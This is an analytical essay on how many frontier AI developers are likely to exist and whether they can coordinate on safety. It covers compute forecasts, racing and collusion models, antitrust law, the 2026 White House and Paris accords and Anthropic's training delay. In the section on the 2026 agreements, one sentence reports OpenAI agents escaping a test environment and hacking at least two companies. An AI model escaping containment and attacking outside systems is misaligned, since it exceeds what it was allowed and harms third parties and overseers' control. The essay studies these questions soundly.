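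Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made the most detailed forecast of how many models will exceed the legal thresholds. They projected the world's AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would be used to train models for release. They divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

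| Models counted | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If a rule's compute threshold rises with the largest training run, the number of new models it covers each year hardly grows. With the threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

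Even those 14 to 16 models could come from very few companies. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI alone released ten versions of GPT-5, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, not counting the small "mini" and "nano" ones. Several may share one large training run. If each developer released five such models a year, 15 models would mean three developers. The count can also understate the number of developers, because a company that modifies someone else's model may take on legal duties without having trained anything large.

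Kumar and Manning's method includes one number that directly limits how many developers there can be, which is the largest training run's share of all the compute that goes into models released that year. If the share is half, at most two companies can train at that scale, and if it is 5%, up to 20 can. By their figures, Gemini Ultra used about 37% in 2023, which leaves room for two. They expected the share to fall as more companies joined in, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples. Inflection had already given up on leading models by the time they wrote, and the other two now trail, so that assumption has held up poorly. The forecast for the number of models could still come true if the remaining developers each release more of them.

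### Subsidies from other businesses and from states

In the entry model, a developer leaves the market when it can't cover its fixed cost. Google and Meta can stay even then. Google needs good AI models to defend its search business, and Meta uses them in its advertising business, so both can lose money on AI models and still gain overall. Amazon and Microsoft train AI models partly to sell computing and office software.

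Such companies affect which developers survive as well as how many. Suppose F is $20 billion and the market can support two developers. If Google and Meta stay regardless, and OpenAI and Anthropic also stay, each earns $6.25 billion before fixed costs and loses nearly $14 billion. Google could cover that loss with about a month's operating profit, while OpenAI would have to find new investors every year. Subsidies therefore temporarily increase the number of developers near the frontier, but they make the independent ones more likely to leave.

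Governments can keep developers going in the same way. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. At third-quarter 2026 rates, that is under $3 billion a quarter, far too little to pay for leading models at American prices. The Chinese firms continue because several belong to or depend on larger businesses, they spend much less on each model, and Beijing wants a domestic supply. Matsuoka adds that public supercomputers, which governments buy to serve a mission, can run open models without having to charge enough to recover the machines' cost.

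Splitting the world market also raises the total number of developers. With S at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, a single market supports five. If China becomes a separate market worth $20 billion, it supports two (√5 ≈ 2.2) and the remaining $80 billion supports four (√20 ≈ 4.5), for a total of six. Political division thus protects some developers that would not survive open competition, though those in the smaller market have less money for research and may fall further behind.

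### Imitation and faster research

Matsuoka estimates that reproducing the abilities of the previous generation of models costs about $40 million in 2026, roughly a fortieth of the cost of a leading training run, and will cost around $5 million by 2030. Hundreds of organisations could afford that. They could start from open-weight models, which have trailed the leading models by about four months on average.

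Imitators add to the total number of developers but leave room for fewer at the frontier. If they took half of the $100 billion market, the rest would support three leading developers rather than five (√12.5 ≈ 3.5). An imitator can't easily become a leader, because companies with older, paid-off chips have much cheaper computing. Matsuoka expects their cost advantage over a newcomer to shrink from 3.2 times in 2026 to 1.9 times in 2027, then widen to between three and four times by the end of the decade, which would make 2027 the best year to enter.

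AI that speeds up its developer's own research could make all these estimates wrong. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and METR guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. If one developer gained 28 points a year on the index while a rival 7 points behind gained the usual 14, the gap would reach 21 points within a year. At the usual pace, the rival's lag would have grown from six months to 18, and most of the nine developers would drop out of even the loosest count.

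The evidence that this has begun is weak. METR studied one company, which redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace when the trend includes other developers' models, and METR can't yet tell whether the change is a single jump or a self-reinforcing speed-up. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record score in the same month. If faster research explains these scores, at least two companies have achieved it, and their customers can use the same models to work faster.

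Together, these estimates suggest that two to four developers will be within six months of the lead in 2028, most of them developers that were already that close in 2026, and that perhaps six to ten will be within a year of it. Subsidies and a separate Chinese market are the main reasons to expect more than the two or three developers in the table's cases for 2030. If one developer led the index by more than a year, which none has done since GPT-4, that would be a strong sign that the number of frontier developers was falling towards one.

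## What the number and kind of developers mean for coordination on safety

If only two to five companies can build models close to the best, their leaders could all meet and agree to slow down. In September 2026 most of them met at the White House and signed voluntary promises about safety, but they did not agree to slow down.

Coordination here means that developers jointly accept limits, tests or delays that each would avoid alone. A safety test that a company would run anyway doesn't count. Coordination is hard because each developer may gain most when its rivals are careful and it is not.

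### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a single race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

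Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In a model of two teams that know each other's capability, the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The weaker team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and that win is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team therefore stays careful as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.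 If e falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. A narrow lead is dangerous in this model, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
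| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams nearly always make a disaster more likely, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Halving the enmity among five teams reduces the danger more than removing two of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

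They also found, less intuitively, that teams take more risks when they know how strong they and their rivals are, because a team cuts corners when it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Public rankings of AI models give developers this kind of knowledge every week.

The percentages are not estimates of real danger, since nobody knows μ or e. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and developers who cannot make deals. The technical lead has often passed from one developer to another, so the real contest has so far been closer to a series of races.

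### How many firms can keep an agreement

Economists have studied repeated contests mostly through price agreements. Suppose n equal firms agree to charge a high price and earn a total profit of π in each period, so each gets π/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the others earns the whole π for one period. The others then cut their prices, and no firm makes a profit afterwards.

If n firms split a profit of π equally each period, and each values next period at δ times this one, keeping the agreement is worth (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) to each firm, while cheating is worth π. The agreement holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. If the firms are unequal, the condition is hardest for the smallest to meet. A firm with a tenth of the market needs a δ of 0.9.

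Experiments suggest that the number of firms affects how easily they collude. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; final version 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. They could collude by producing less than the equilibrium amount, at which no firm would gain by changing its output alone.

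Two firms colluded to some extent. Three firms usually produced about the equilibrium amount. Four or five firms never colluded and usually produced the equilibrium amount or more.

People might need more time to learn to collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play 1,200 periods, pairs gradually learned to do so, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

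*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several group-size effects from experiments in which the firms could not communicate. AI developers can talk to each other, which may help them coordinate. In one comparison of two firms with three, the effect was not statistically significant when the participants were managers. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect three developers to coordinate more easily than five, but they don't show that five would fail.

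### Checking compliance and the prize for cheating

Companies can see a rival's prices but not what it is training. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its owner is keeping a promise to pause or working on the next model. If rivals take k periods to notice cheating, the condition for cooperation to hold becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Developers | δ needed if rivals notice after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
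|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

At ordinary interest rates, δ is about 0.98 a quarter, which is high enough for every case in the table. But a developer may doubt that the contest will last. If it sees a one-in-five chance each quarter that the agreement will end for a reason other than cheating, its δ drops to about 0.78. Three developers could then keep an agreement if cheating were detected within one quarter, but not if detection took two. Two developers could keep an agreement even with the two-quarter delay, while five could not keep one with either delay.

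Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They would shorten the delay, but they might also reveal how strong each company is, which is dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, where two firms choose their speed over time, hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their work. The two results differ partly because Armstrong and colleagues leave no room for an agreement. Evaluators could reduce the conflict between these results if they confirmed that a developer had kept to a limit but did not publish its test scores.

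The gain from cheating is a bigger difficulty. A firm that undercuts a price agreement earns extra profit for one period, but a developer that ignores a pause might get so far ahead that its rivals can never punish it. It would then earn π in every period rather than π/n, so no value of δ below 1 would make it keep its promise.

Only the risk of disaster would deter a developer from cheating on an agreement. Suppose that the agreement is completely safe if everyone keeps to it, that a developer who cheats wins the whole prize unless disaster follows, and that in a disaster it loses only the prize. With n developers, cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two developers and 80% for five. If a disaster also does the cheating developer harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, these thresholds fall to 5% and 8%.

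Much of the disagreement about racing is about these numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the risk of disaster, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. On this view, developers mostly need assurance that others will hold back, which is easier to provide than punishment.

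The record up to December 2026 gives this view some support, because no technical lead since GPT-4's has lasted long enough to be worth a large risk. AI that speeds up its developer's own research could change that.

Safety agreements have an advantage over price agreements because governments break up price cartels but could enforce a safety limit with inspections and fines. Developers would then not have to punish one another for violations.

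### The developer that is behind

A small or trailing developer has the least to gain from keeping everyone where they are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simple race with a safe and an unsafe way to advance, participants who were behind chose the unsafe way more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done before. The laboratory game had none of the boards, lawyers or reputations that restrain a real company, but a trailing company has the same incentive.

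In September 2026 Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, made the corresponding objection to the leaders in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and argued that it therefore should not be trusted to set the pace. A limit that freezes current positions favors whoever is ahead. A limit that applied only above a certain level of ability would bind the leaders first and let others catch up, though the racing model implies that a narrower lead brings its own dangers.

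### Whether incumbents make agreement easier

Google can wait because its older businesses are very profitable, while OpenAI is losing money and depends on new investors. A disaster would also harm an incumbent more, because lawsuits and angry customers could damage its older businesses. Governments already have ways to constrain these companies. Google, for instance, is under a six-year court order over its search contracts.

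The same income also lets an incumbent stay in a race that would bankrupt an entrant, so it has less need for an agreement to slow down. Google can't treat AI as a sideline either, because it put AI answers into search to keep its users. If it delayed a model and OpenAI did not, Google would risk its main business. Its history with regulators could also discourage cooperation, because a company that has lost a monopoly case has good reason to avoid meeting with rivals about limiting what they sell.

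Shared ownership lowers enmity only slightly. If Google owns about a tenth of Anthropic, a win for Anthropic is a little better for Google than a total loss, and enmity (e) falls from 1 to perhaps 0.9. If all three teams in the racing model had stakes of that size, and each knew only its own capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 46%.

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, Parekh notes, though public shareholders might be expected to punish delay. This first test is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and a short delay. The founders have most of the votes in any case.

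### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better models restricts what customers can buy, whatever its motive. In the leading precedent on safety, the National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

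The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. One thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would object to a plan. One respondent noted that industries have long used safety standards to suppress competition.

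Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that developers went beyond asking for guidance and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's suspicion that the request would protect large developers from competition is reasonable, since complying with safety rules is a fixed cost, and higher fixed costs leave room for fewer developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

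Coordination already carries legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the case from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

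The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives quiet, and talking is one of the few advantages developers have over participants in an experiment.

Legislation would avoid most of the problem. Companies that obey the same statute have not made a deal with one another, and American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. This helps explain why so many of the 2026 proposals were addressed to the federal government.

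### What developers agreed to in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown.

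The signatories said competition was too intense for any one laboratory to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI had helped draft the wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, and Altman said this had made it pause its own training. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a company statement in which OpenAI expected a need to slow down only "at some point in the future".

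In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
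2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as sufficient.

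Six weeks later, on 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed a declaration in France. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the companies also promised ways to shut models down but set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

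| Developer | Kind | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Entrant | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Entrant | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Entrant | Signed | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Entrant | Did not sign | Signed |
| Google | Incumbent | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Incumbent | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Incumbent | Did not sign | Signed |

Whether a company is an incumbent explains little about who signed. Politics may explain more, since the US government hosted one document and declined to sign the other. Shared ownership doesn't explain much either, because Google has a large stake in Anthropic but did not sign with it in Paris. The two leading developers signed both documents, which fits the idea that leaders have the most to gain from a common pace, but two companies are very little evidence.

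Neither document required a developer to delay a model. Outside audits may be a real concession for some signatories, but by the strict definition there was little coordination in 2026.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came closer to real limits. It proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

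At the rates of progress seen since late 2024, the six-week postponement amounts to roughly two to four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is less than Anthropic's lead over Google that autumn, but it could still put Anthropic behind OpenAI, with which it was tied.

Anthropic took these steps alone, but they could lead to coordination. People in the race experiment responded to what their opponents had done, and rivals can copy a delay they can see. Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practice, because other companies become interested in a safety measure when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. That seems plausible for measures that attract staff and require little sacrifice. It seems less plausible for long delays, which require more sacrifice and which no rival had matched by early December.

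Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. OpenAI was more sympathetic, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section of *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to OpenAI's own wish to pace development.

### Congress and China

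Three proposals before the US Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, the leading developers would release about ten models in that time. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, may be keener on such laws, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

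American law would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. No Chinese developer signed either of the autumn's agreements, although four of the nine developers within a year of the lead in mid-2026 were Chinese. Their best models are mostly open-weight, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. That gives the Chinese government a reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind. In September the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but would not restrict AI development in either country.

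Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If a 90-day wait delayed every American generation by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers kept their old pace, the American lead would shrink by six months over two generations. The loss would probably be smaller, because the wait would restrict only the use of a new model to build its successor. Chinese developers also learn partly by following American ones, so slower American progress would slow them too.
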